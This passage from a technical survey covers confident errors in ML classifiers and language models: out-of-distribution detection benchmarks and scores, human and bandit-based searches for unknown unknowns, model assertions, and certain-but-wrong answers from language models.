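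The largest network tested was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which learned from an internet-scale collection of images without labels. Its Oracle error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%. By the earlier bound on overlapping populations, the share of novel images whose representations are distributed exactly like those of familiar images is at most twice the Oracle error, or a little over 10% if the error is close to 5%. With the same network, softmax confidence accepted 56% of the novel images at the usual threshold. Complete overlap can explain only a small part of these acceptances, although partial overlap may explain more.

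Scaling reduces the error from indistinguishable features, but very slowly on ImageNet-OOD. A large gap also remains between the Oracle and the best real detector, and selecting features with the help of novel images would close much of it. So even with a strong network, much of the difficulty is in knowing which features matter.

### Uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate

Li and colleagues argue that low epistemic uncertainty does not show that an input is familiar, so ensembles and other methods that estimate it do not avoid these problems. Epistemic uncertainty depends on how well the training data settle the answer, so it disappears with enough data, even though novel inputs can still occur. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, a model would become certain of its parameters, and its epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero for every input, including photographs of airplanes,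 which it had never seen.

To illustrate this, they trained only a last layer, on features from an existing network, to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. They represented uncertainty about its weights with a bell-shaped distribution. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a model with no uncertainty about its weights.

The argument assumes that more data eventually settle every parameter, which is plausible for a small last layer but not for every model. The white dog is a counterexample. Suppose that a model has two features, each equal to 1 or −1. Colour is 1 for a white or brown coat and −1 for a black one, and nose is 1 for a cat's nose and −1 for a dog's. The model computes

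logit for cat = a · colour + b · nose

Every training cat has the logit a + b, and every training dog has −(a + b). The white dog has a − b. More photographs of black dogs and light-coloured cats help estimate a + b but not a − b, so a model with correct uncertainty estimates would remain unsure about the white dog however much of this data it had. But an ensemble would miss this uncertainty if all its members had learned the colour rule. Li and colleagues are right that epistemic uncertainty and novelty are different quantities, but epistemic uncertainty need not vanish with more data for the inputs where it is most useful.

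### Unseen classes that draw high confidence

AUROC and FPR@95 count all novel images alike, whether the classifier was confident about them or not. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measure the confident errors directly. Their rate considers only images from unseen classes that the classifier labels with at least 90% confidence:

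rate = (confident unseen-class images that the detector accepts) / (all confident unseen-class images)

The tests used a linear classifier trained on frozen features from a smaller DINOv2 network. They covered three image collections: 100 familiar and 100 unseen bird species, 50 familiar and 50 unseen aircraft variants, and 500 familiar ImageNet classes with 49,000 images from similar unseen classes. With softmax confidence at its default threshold, the rates were 44.2% for birds, 86.9% for aircraft and 76.3% for ImageNet.

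These results also show how common confident errors were. The detector rejected some images with confidence above 90%, so its threshold must have been higher than that, and every image it accepted had confidence above 90%. It accepted 16.3% of all the unseen birds and 44.2% of those with confidence above 90%, so the confident errors must have made up 16.3/44.2, or 37%, of the unseen birds. The same calculation gives 36% for aircraft and 28% for ImageNet.

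Chen and colleagues' own method, EGUR-A, tests whether the class that the classifier proposes has enough evidence to accept the image. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the image is close to training examples of the proposed class, whether it is clearly closer to them than to examples of any other class, whether its nearest neighbours mostly belong to that class, and whether the class average is clearly the nearest average. Keep only the weakest of the four results.
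2. Measure the residual, the part of the representation that lies outside the main directions in which familiar representations vary.
3. Combine the two into a risk and accept the image if the risk is below a threshold:

risk = α · (1 − weakest result) + (1 − α) · residual

A rule sets the weight α from familiar images alone. It chose 0.8 for birds, 0.6 for aircraft and 0.2 for ImageNet.

A strict detector accepts fewer confident errors simply because it accepts fewer images. The table therefore also compares the methods when each rejects the same share of familiar images. ViM is an existing score that combines a residual with the logits.

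| | Birds | Aircraft | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default threshold: familiar images rejected** | 23.8% | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Confident errors accepted, softmax confidence | 44.2% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| **Matched thresholds: familiar images rejected** | 41.1% | 69.8% | 23.8% |
| Confident errors accepted, softmax confidence | 26.1% | 32.6% | 84.7% |
| Confident errors accepted, ViM | 24.6% | 9.7% | 36.0% |
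| Confident errors accepted, EGUR-A | 19.8% | 7.1% | 33.6% |

All the methods use the same frozen features, so many of the errors that softmax confidence accepts can be detected without new information. On aircraft and ImageNet, ViM catches most of the errors that EGUR-A catches. On ImageNet, a plain mixture of softmax confidence and the residual did slightly better than EGUR-A, at 32.3%.

EGUR-A rejects many familiar images, including 41% of birds and 70% of aircraft. Only 27% of the familiar aircraft images are both accepted and correctly labelled. A system that sent 70% of ordinary cases to a person would save little work. On ImageNet, EGUR-A rejects 24% of familiar images and still accepts a third of the confident errors.

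Standard metrics can also favour a detector that is worse at catching confident errors. On birds, softmax confidence had the highest AUROC (0.852, against 0.826 for ViM and 0.806 for EGUR-A), although it accepted the largest number of confident errors. FPR@95 ranked the three in the opposite order, with EGUR-A best at 49.1% and softmax confidence worst at 82.4%.

Chen and colleagues also argue that stronger features can make the problem worse, but their comparison shows only that stronger features don't remove confident errors. When they replaced a ResNet-50 with DINOv2 on the aircraft images, the share of confident errors that softmax confidence accepted rose from 48.4% to 86.9%. However, they did not match the thresholds, and the share of familiar images both accepted and correctly labelled also rose, from 10.1% to 49.5%, so the detector may have become more permissive. Each network also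 has its own set of confident errors, so the 48.4% and 86.9% refer to different sets of images.

### Better classifiers as better detectors

Evidence suggests that more accurate classifiers usually detect unseen classes better. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on some classes of five standard image collections and tested them on the remaining or related classes. Across three training methods, the correlation between accuracy on familiar classes and AUROC on unseen ones was 0.95. Among networks of different designs trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes similar to the familiar ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99.

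They used this relationship to improve the simplest detector, softmax confidence. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 0.577 for it on a collection with 20 familiar and 180 unseen classes. Longer training, more varied image alterations and softer training labels raised this to 0.827, above the 0.793 of the best specialised method at the time. Using the maximum logit instead of softmax confidence raised it to 0.830. Part of the apparent progress of specialised detectors may have come from better training of the classifier.

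Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Training on unlimited data with the usual objective would produce a calibrated classifier, so they expect more accurate classifiers to be closer to calibrated and their confidence to be more meaningful. This is reasonable for familiar images, but calibration is defined over the distribution that the training data come from, so a perfectly calibrated classifier of cats and dogs could still give every airplane 99% confidence.

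Later results qualify the relationship between accuracy and novelty detection. Li and colleagues plotted the AUROC of softmax confidence against accuracy for 54 ImageNet models. The trend was nearly linear up to about 75% accuracy, but above that, the results on ImageNet-OOD varied much more. The models that did best on ImageNet-OOD had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of its supposedly novel images. Vaze and colleagues found the same overlap between training data and test images for a ViT that did unusually well in their tests.

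*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet and differing only in their training recipes. According to a summary by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, the average AUROC of 21 detectors rose with accuracy up to the original training recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images. No detector was best for all the recipes.

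### The Semantic Shift Benchmark and the familiarity trap

Vaze and colleagues also built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which sorts unseen classes by their similarity to the familiar ones. For ImageNet, they used its category tree, in which "elephant" sits under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". They added up each candidate class's distances along the tree to the 1,000 familiar classes, ranked the candidates by this total and chose 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard classes. For birds, they compared species on 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit, with medium and hard classes combined where a collection has both.

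| Familiar classes | Accuracy | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 86.2% | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| 98 car models | 97.1% | 0.940 | 0.822 |
| 50 aircraft variants | 91.7% | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.8% | 0.787 | 0.728 |

The similarity of the unseen classes to the training classes mattered much more than their number. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unseen classes lowered AUROC by about 0.006, roughly a tenth of the AUROC difference between the easy and hard ImageNet classes.

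Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, call the underlying problem the "familiarity trap", in which people or programs confuse a new category with a similar known one, and a classifier does so with high confidence. One of their examples is a mushroom-identification app that mistakes a poisonous species for an edible one it was trained to recognize. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis would predict such errors, since a similar species has most of the familiar features.

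Researchers trained networks from scratch on 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species, so no earlier training could have included the unseen classes. They measured an unseen class's novelty by the number of steps up the biological classification to a group shared with the training species. An unseen species in the same genus as a familiar one is one step away, and plants and fungi are seven steps from birds. Using the maximum logit to detect species one step away gave an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects.

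Detection generally became easier with distance, but harder again between six steps and seven. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants are often in the background of bird and insect photographs, so the networks had learned to treat plants as familiar. If so, detectors can miss even biologically remote inputs. Among the detection scores, the maximum logit worked best for close relatives and disagreement within an ensemble worked best for the most distant classes. Nearest-neighbour distance did worst at both extremes.

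They trained a network to recognise species while penalising any information in its representation that revealed the broader groups. This was meant to make close relatives easier to separate by reducing the network's reliance on features that related species share. AUROC for the closest unseen species rose from 0.680 to 0.699 for birds and from 0.753 to 0.766 for insects, but detection of more distant classes got worse. Strengthening the penalty improved detection of close relatives further, up to a point, but reduced accuracy on familiar species. Higher accuracy and better detection therefore do not always go together, although these gains in detection were small.

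### The search for a better score

Researchers continue to propose scores that work with an existing classifier. Pasarkar and Dieng's Vendi Novelty Score measures how much an image would add to the diversity of a class. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with N representations, each rescaled to length one, and define diversity as

V = 1 / Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²

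where Kᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of representations i and j divided by N. If all N representations are identical, V is 1, and if they are all at right angles to one another, V is N. V is thus a kind of effective number of different items. The novelty of an image with respect to a class is the increase in log V when the image joins that class. The full score combines these increases over the classifier's most probable classes, giving more weight to the more probable ones. In some cases it also subtracts a similar measure for the training set as a whole.

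Pasarkar and Dieng compared it with 11 other detectors on three ImageNet classifiers. The table gives average FPR@95. The hard classes come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and NINCO is the collection that Rabinowitz and colleagues used to test COSTARR.

| Novel images | Softmax confidence | Best of the 11 | Vendi Novelty Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard unseen classes | 80.6% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
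| NINCO | 65.1% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Wildlife photographs (iNaturalist) | 41.1% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Textures | 59.4% | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 51.9% | 32.2% | 28.6% |

The new score had the lowest average miss rate, 39.0% against 45.1% for the runner-up. It missed less than a third as many wildlife photographs as softmax confidence did, but it still missed about three in four images from the hard classes. Pasarkar and Dieng chose the score's three settings using images of random noise as stand-ins for novel ones, and they acknowledge that noise may not represent the inputs a deployed system receives.

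No score is best for every network and every kind of novelty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores on networks trained on four collections of small images, and grouped those that were statistically indistinguishable. For VGG-13, a conventional image network, energy and the maximum logit were among the best on near novelty, but scores based on distances or class boundaries matched or beat them as the novelty became more distant. For fine-tuned ViTs, the best scores were often those that measure a residual or how well a few main directions reconstruct the representation. Li and colleagues tested two methods that combine features and logits, ViM and a simple sum of Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence, and found that neither was consistently better than Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence used separately.

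A developer without novel examples therefore needs another way to choose a score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would work well from the training data alone. Late in training, the representations of each class tend to cluster around their average, and the averages align with the weights of the last layer. The researchers measured this clustering and alignment in VGG-13 networks and used the measurements to predict a shortlist of about eight scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best score on each shortlist and the best of all 22 scores was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap left by applying the strongest single score to every network. Part of this advantage comes from taking the best of about eight scores, but random shortlists of the same size did worse. For ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs, however, the predicted shortlists were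 no better than random ones.

### What depends on the choice of novel classes

In all these tests, someone chose the novel images, and that choice affects the results as much as the detector does. Judging by its results, the Vendi Novelty Score would miss about 19% of novel inputs if 90% of them resembled the wildlife photographs and 10% the hard unseen classes, and about 70% if the proportions were reversed. We can't tell from a benchmark which mixture a hospital or a car will encounter. There is also no evidence that the five collections are equally common, as averaging over them implies.

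Poor labelling has also made some older tests look too hard. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning 11 popular collections of novel images lowered average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, with effects on individual collections ranging from 0.7 to 25.1 percentage points. Some apparent misses were presumably familiar objects that the detector had been right to accept. The same work introduces a harder test, with novel images drawn from ImageNet's own validation set. None of the 21 detectors it tried had an FPR@95 below 64.4% with any network, so even the best detectors missed most of the novel images. For every network, a version of Mahalanobis distance was either the best detector or within 2.3 percentage points of it.

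Earlier training creates the opposite bias. DINOv2 learned from images across the internet, which may well include the birds and aircraft that Chen and colleagues treat as unseen. The classifier's last layer has no label for an unseen class in such a test, but the rest of the network may already represent that class well. Results could be worse for a class that is new to the whole network.

Whether a class is novel also depends on the user's purpose, as Li and colleagues note. A photograph of an unlisted dog breed is novel for a classifier of dog breeds but not for one that separates dogs from cats.

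Finally, these benchmarks test only unseen classes, which are just one kind of novelty that matters. The white dog does not belong to an unseen class, so a network could do well on all the benchmarks and still label white dogs as cats with high confidence. To find that error, someone has to think of collecting photographs of white dogs or come across the error in use.

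## Searches for unknown unknowns in working classifiers

The detector tests above start with novel images that someone has already collected. A firm that runs a classifier has to find the confident errors in a large stream of inputs without knowing which inputs are novel. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, explain why ordinary checking is bad at finding these errors. Their example is a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Nobody tells the firm when its classifier passes a hateful page as harmless, whereas a cardholder will usually report a fraud that the bank's model missed.

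Suppose that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and that the classifier is right about 95% of the pages of each kind. (The paper calls this a "95% error rate", but the sum works only if 95% is the accuracy.) The number of missed hateful pages in a random sample of 20,000 is then

20,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 1

The classifier also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 19,980 harmless pages, so people who checked the whole sample would find these false alarms and one miss.

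Firms therefore tend to use stratified sampling, which divides the confidence scores into equal bands and takes the same number of pages from each. This finds more errors per page because it includes more uncertain predictions, where errors are common. Checking only the least certain pages would find the most errors, but they would all be known unknowns.

### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and had trusted reviewers decide what each page really contained. The first designs didn't work well:

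1. At first, players submitted web addresses and waited minutes or hours for the reviewers' verdict, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well.
2. The researchers then showed players the classifier's answer immediately. Players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which are much easier to find than hateful pages it has passed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.
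3. Next, the researchers split the game into two tasks, one for each direction of error. This let them reject unsuitable submissions at once, such as a page that the classifier had clearly flagged when the task was to find missed hate speech.
4. Finally, they tied the payment to the size of the error. A page that the classifier got wrong with nearly 100% confidence earned 50 cents, and less confident errors earned proportionally less.

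With the final design, 27% of the pages submitted for hate speech were classifier errors, against 9% under stratified sampling. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were over 25% and 16%. These percentages somewhat overstate the game's success, because players could see the classifier's answer and drop pages it had got right before submitting. The severity of the errors is more informative. The classifiers had passed a quarter of the misclassified pages that players found as harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors from stratified sampling were close calls.

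Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors formed patterns. They trained a new model only on errors from the game, to separate offensive pages that the original classifier had passed from harmless ones it had flagged. The new model did fairly well on errors held back from its training, which suggests that the errors had something in common. It may also have partly learned to reverse the original classifier's answers, which would separate the two groups perfectly because the classifier was wrong about all these pages. But a reversed rule should also have worked on the errors from stratified sampling, and the new model did poorly on those.

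Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) announced a similar contest to find unaltered photographs that people interpret reliably and that many models confidently get wrong.

### Letting an algorithm choose the questions

Players of Beat the Machine have to think of the failures themselves. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people an easier job, in which an algorithm picks inputs from a fixed collection and labellers only say what each one is. The algorithm uses the classifier's answers and confidence, but needs no access to its internal values or training data. The user first names a class for which false positives are costly, such as "cat". The search covers all inputs that the classifier assigned to this class with more than 65% confidence, and it works as follows:

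1. List combinations of features that recur in these inputs. For film reviews, one combination might be "contains *great* and does not contain *not*".
2. Use these combinations to divide the inputs into groups. The algorithm prefers groups with short descriptions whose members have similar features and similar confidence, and which differ from the other groups.
3. Ask a labeller about one random input from each group.
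4. For every group i, calculate

   average reward in group i + √(2 log N / Nᵢ)

   and ask about a random input from the group with the highest result. Repeat this step until the budget runs out.

The reward is 1 for an unknown unknown and 0 for a correct prediction, minus a penalty for the labeller's time. Nᵢ is the number of questions asked about group i, and N is the total. Suppose 20 questions have been asked, including ten about group A that revealed three unknown unknowns and two about group B that revealed none. Ignoring the penalty, A scores 0.30 + 0.77 = 1.07 and B scores 0 + 1.73 = 1.73, so the next question goes to B because less is known about it.

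Rules of this kind are called bandit algorithms, after the problem of a gambler who must learn which slot machine pays best while playing. Lakkaraju and colleagues adapted the standard rule because each labelled input leaves its group, so a group that was rich in errors may soon have few left. In their version, older results count for less as the group shrinks. If a group had 40 unlabelled inputs when a result came in and has 30 now, that result has three quarters of its original weight.

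The method assumes that confident errors cluster, so that finding one makes others nearby more likely. It also assumes that the available features can describe the clusters. If the features recorded only coat colour, a white dog would fall into the same group as the white cats, as it does under feature collapse. Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that no method could do better than blind search without this second assumption.

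They tested the method on four collections and created the errors themselves. For two collections of sentences about films, they removed some groups of sentences from the training data. They also trained a classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books, and trained another on photographs of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. In all four collections, the errors were concentrated in fewer groups than if the inputs had been assigned to groups at random. With the photographs, the algorithm made many queries about white chihuahuas and brown dogs and few about white cats, which the training data already included.

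The full method also beat random sampling and sampling the least confident predictions. Two other baselines selected the inputs furthest from the training data for labeling, much as a novelty detector would. Both did worse than the bandit, even though the bandit had no access to the training data. In these tests, a few true labels were a better guide to confident errors than distance from the training data.

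### Finding different errors

A bandit that finds a cluster of errors will keep returning to it. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) trained a network on photographs without black cats, then searched for cats that it labelled as dogs. Most of the first five errors from an ideal bandit were similar-looking tabbies near a cage. They object that Lakkaraju and colleagues' reward is the same for a near-duplicate of a known error as for the first sign of a new weakness. The reward also doesn't depend on how much of a weak region the errors reveal or how many inputs the region contains.

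Their own measure rewards a set of discovered errors S for how well it covers the whole collection:

coverage = Σₓ cₓ · max(similarity of x to each error in S)

Here cₓ is the classifier's confidence in its answer for input x, and the similarity falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. Suppose the collection has two groups of ten near-identical photographs, all with 90% confidence, and the similarity between the groups is 0. The first error found in one group adds 10 × 0.9 = 9. A second error from the same group adds nothing, while one from the other group adds another 9.

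At each step, their search picks the input with the highest expected gain in coverage, based on the errors found so far in that input's cluster. They compared it with the bandit and with an ideal search that was given the locations of all the errors in advance.

| Collection | Gain in coverage over the bandit | Share of the ideal search's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and subjective sentences | 24% | 63% |
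| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Book reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

A gain over the bandit is expected, since the bandit was not designed to maximise coverage. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) reports a more serious problem. When Maurer and Bennette reran the search 1,000 times on samples from the same four collections, asking about the least confident predictions above 65% gave higher median coverage in every comparison, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had found. They attribute this to the formula, which uses the confidence of the inputs near an error but not the confidence of the error itself. An error with 66% confidence therefore earns a large reward if its neighbours have 99%.

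Repeated finds may also matter less than they seemed to. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) later found, in tests on three image collections, that the bandit, the coverage search and random sampling all spread their queries about equally widely.

### Finding more errors than expected

Maurer and Bennette also question the definition of an unknown unknown that these searches use. Even a calibrated classifier makes some errors above 65% confidence, so a search that counts all of them can succeed without revealing anything wrong with the confidence scores. They propose comparing the errors found with the number that the scores predict:

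discovery ratio = (errors found) / Σ (1 − confidence)

The sum covers all the inputs that labellers checked. If they check 50 predictions made with 80% confidence, they should find 10 errors. Finding 10 gives a ratio of 1, which means the confidence was accurate, and finding 20 gives a ratio of 2, which suggests overconfidence.

Their own search uses a reward adapted from the problem of where to build warehouses. It gives each error a reward of log(1/(1 − c)), which is 1.2 at a confidence c of 70% and 4.6 at 99%, and subtracts the average distance from an input to the nearest discovered error. As answers come in, a small statistical model learns which inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong. On the cats and dogs, its median discovery ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On the two collections of film sentences, where the classifiers were most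 overconfident at relatively low confidence, all the searches did about equally well.

Bennette and colleagues look for suspicious predictions before asking for any labels. They measure how much they have to change a photograph's pixels before the classifier changes its answer. More confident predictions usually need larger changes, so they fit a curve of the typical change at each level of confidence. Labellers then check the photographs that fall furthest below the curve, because an answer that changes unusually easily may depend on a fragile feature, such as a light-coloured patch.

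They first corrected each classifier's confidence scores on separate familiar data, so that ordinary miscalibration couldn't explain the results. On a cat-and-dog classifier, again trained without black cats, the search found four times as many errors as expected in the first 20 questions, while the other searches found almost exactly the expected number. After 50 questions, this search had still found more than twice as many as expected. When they trained a classifier on colour photographs of faces and tested it on grey ones, all the searches found more errors than expected, but this one had the highest ratio of found to expected errors.

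Many of the cat-and-dog errors were light-coloured dogs, or dogs on light backgrounds, that the network had labelled as cats, much like the white-dog example. The search found them using only the classifier's answers to altered photographs, so these answers can reveal errors that its confidence in the original photograph does not. But this presumably works only if the classifier still responds to the evidence against its original answer. In one case, the altered photograph made the network rely on a dog's dark nose instead of a light-coloured hand. A network that relied only on colour would have no such evidence, so changing its label for a white dog should take about as much alteration as for a white cat.

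A high discovery ratio also doesn't mean that most of the selected predictions are wrong. If their average confidence is 95%, a ratio of 4 still leaves 80% of them correct. The search for low-confidence predictions found more errors in total.

*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to other kinds of data by first training a second model to imitate the classifier. The extended method found about twice the expected number of errors in a classifier of speech sounds. In a classifier of film sentences that was hardly overconfident, it found about the expected number, while the other searches found fewer.

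### Adding human knowledge

*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combines the game with the bandit. The method first derives simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions, such as "a review that contains *best* and not *bad* is positive". A worker then sees a review that fits one of the rules and reports an error if the classifier has mislabelled it. Otherwise, the worker tries to edit the review so that its meaning changes but the rule still applies, for example by changing "The best film of the year" to "The best part was leaving early".

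The method beat Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews and 68.5% on text messages, measured by the errors found minus the cost of the workers' time. Much of the benefit came from the workers and the rules, since choosing rules at random did about as well as choosing them with a bandit. The rules helped a great deal on food reviews and text messages, but not on film reviews, where they were a poor guide to the classifier's predictions. The comparison also favours the method because it can create new errors, while Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit must find them in a fixed collection. An edited review shows that the classifier has a weakness, but not that real users will write such a review.

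Photographs are harder to edit, so in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) use descriptions instead. They trained a classifier on images of birds, zebras and trains, then also gave it images of airplanes, giraffes and clocks. When the classifier was wrong, its confidence averaged 0.785 on the three classes missing from its training and 0.678 on the classes it knew. It labeled one airplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

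To find such errors, they ranked the other photographs by their similarity to a given one, first using a pretrained network's features and then using the nouns in human-written captions. A photograph was suspicious if the two rankings disagreed. The airplane, for example, may be close to birds in the network's features, but its captions resemble those of other airplanes. This method found more errors than either the bandit or the coverage search. When the researchers added 100 suspicious photographs to the training data in each round, accuracy over all six classes rose from 46% to 82% by the tenth round. The classifier's confidence in its remaining wrong answers for the missing classes fell early on, which turned some unknown unknowns into known unknowns.

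However, the comparison favors the search that uses captions, because every photograph in the test had captions from five people, and these usually name the object. The bandit and the coverage search needed one label for each photograph they selected and no human input on the rest. The experiment shows that human descriptions contain evidence that the network's features lack or underweight, but not that using them finds errors with little human effort.

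A developer's knowledge can take less work to use because one rule applies to any number of inputs. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) have developers write programs that check whether a model's outputs make sense together. For example, a car shouldn't vanish from one frame of a video and return in the next. Each check took at most 60 lines of code. To measure the checks' precision, the researchers examined 50 random cases flagged by each one.

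| Check | Flagged cases with a wrong model output |
|---|---|
| A face in a television scene keeps the same identity, gender and hair colour | 100% |
| A heart rhythm does not change and change back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Three vehicles in a picture do not overlap heavily | 100% |
| A car's camera and laser scanner detect the same vehicles | 98% |
| A vehicle does not briefly disappear from a video | 96% |
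| A vehicle does not appear in a video only briefly | 88% |

The checks also caught confident errors, including some in street video with higher confidence than 94% of all the network's detections. Training on the flagged cases, with inconsistent outputs replaced by corrected ones and no new human labels, raised a standard accuracy score for detecting vehicles in the video from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100.

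The checks can have high precision and still miss most errors. Each one tests for a failure that a developer has already thought of, and it needs something to compare, such as neighbouring frames or a second sensor. If a classifier labelled a white dog as a cat in every frame of a video, its outputs would be consistent and none of these checks would flag them.

### How many errors remain

None of these searches can estimate how many confident errors are still undiscovered. They select inputs that look suspicious or that people expect the classifier to get wrong, so the share of errors among those inputs is a poor estimate of the share among all inputs. A search may stop finding errors because few are left or because it misses the inputs where the rest occur.

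A random sample does allow an estimate of the error rate. If n randomly chosen predictions contain no errors, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. But to show this way that missed hate speech makes up less than one page in 20,000, people would have to check about 60,000 random pages and find no misses. Beat the Machine was meant to avoid that much checking.

Researchers can count the missed errors in a benchmark because they know every label. Chen and colleagues report that their detector rejected 189 of 281 unseen birds that softmax had accepted with high confidence, leaving 92 that both methods accepted. Most of the searches described above also ran on fully labelled collections, and in many of them the researchers had created the errors by removing a known group from the training data. The results show which searches find that kind of gap quickly, but not how common such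 gaps are in working classifiers or whether the errors there cluster as neatly.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an automated judge with thorough human review in a working system of AI agents that carry out transactions in conversation with users. Over several batches, the judge caught about 18% of the systematic error patterns that people confirmed. The paper presents this figure only as a rough guide. It counts kinds of error rather than individual errors, and it leaves out any pattern that the reviewers also missed.

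Human labels can't always serve as the standard either. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a collection of 400,000 labelled documents with frequent, systematic errors in the labels. Programs that look for wrong labels usually flag those to which a trained model assigns a low probability. Here the model had learned the same mistakes and was confident in them, so people had to review the documents again to establish the error rate.

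Correcting the errors that a check finds may also make a system look safer than it is. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that when developers repeatedly correct a model using the same imperfect checker, the errors the checker can't detect will persist unless the corrections happen to fix them too. If a model makes 100 errors and the checker can detect 80 of them, repeated correction could bring the checker's count close to zero while the other 20 remain.

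## Confident wrong answers in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, so its answers come with a measure of confidence, as a classifier's labels do. Most studies of language models' confident errors use ordinary trivia and science questions, much like the text the models learned from. They test whether wrong answers can be detected from a model's outputs and internal values. Only a few test whether new inputs can be detected in the same way.

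### Novel text and invented species

In one test, Li and colleagues gave novel inputs to BART, an older language model, which had been trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The model labelled 96.3% of familiar pairs correctly. The novel pairs came from SNLI, which uses image captions, and QNLI, which uses questions about Wikipedia articles. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, four scores computed from the logits, including softmax confidence and energy, missed 95.0% to 95.7% of the SNLI pairs, which is no better than guessing. For QNLI, the paper reports a miss rate (FPR@95) above 92% in its text but 82.6% to 88.4% in its detailed results.

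These are the rates at which novel inputs went undetected, whether or not BART labeled them correctly. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART may label many caption pairs correctly, and accepting those does no harm. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which the three labels don't fit well, so misses there are more likely to matter.

A newer test uses inputs for which every substantive answer is wrong. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on the names of 200 invented species. The models had to put each species in a knowledge group or reply "NA" if it was unknown. They assigned a group in 33.6% of replies. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model, so some models handle this kind of novelty well, although a model that replied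 "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score. The test did not record how confident the models were in their wrong replies.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

When a model gives a wrong answer with confidence, the cause may simply be that it learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for a stranger case, in which the model can produce the right answer and still gives a wrong one with high certainty. They searched two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, as follows:

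1. Ask the question six times, after three worked examples. One answer takes the most probable token at each step, and the other five sample from the probabilities. Keep the question if all six answers are right.
2. Ask it again after a different introduction and a single worked example. Keep the answer if it is now wrong.
3. Measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer, and count the error as certain if this exceeds a threshold.

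In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains spelling mistakes, two students named Alice and Bob only need to pass a test.

They measured certainty in three ways: by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most probable token, and by semantic entropy. Semantic entropy requires several sampled answers. It groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups. The threshold is the value t that minimises

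(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

calculated on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it.

An error can count as "certain" here at a probability well below one. For the Mistral model with the child's introduction, the threshold was a probability of 0.5. About 20% of the errors exceeded it, but many of these did not have a probability close to one. The results are clearer for the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, where about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The first token's probability can also be misleading, because a model may assign a high probability to "New" but split the next token's probability between "York" and "Delhi". Errors made with certainty also appeared when certainty was measured by semantic entropy, which avoids that problem.

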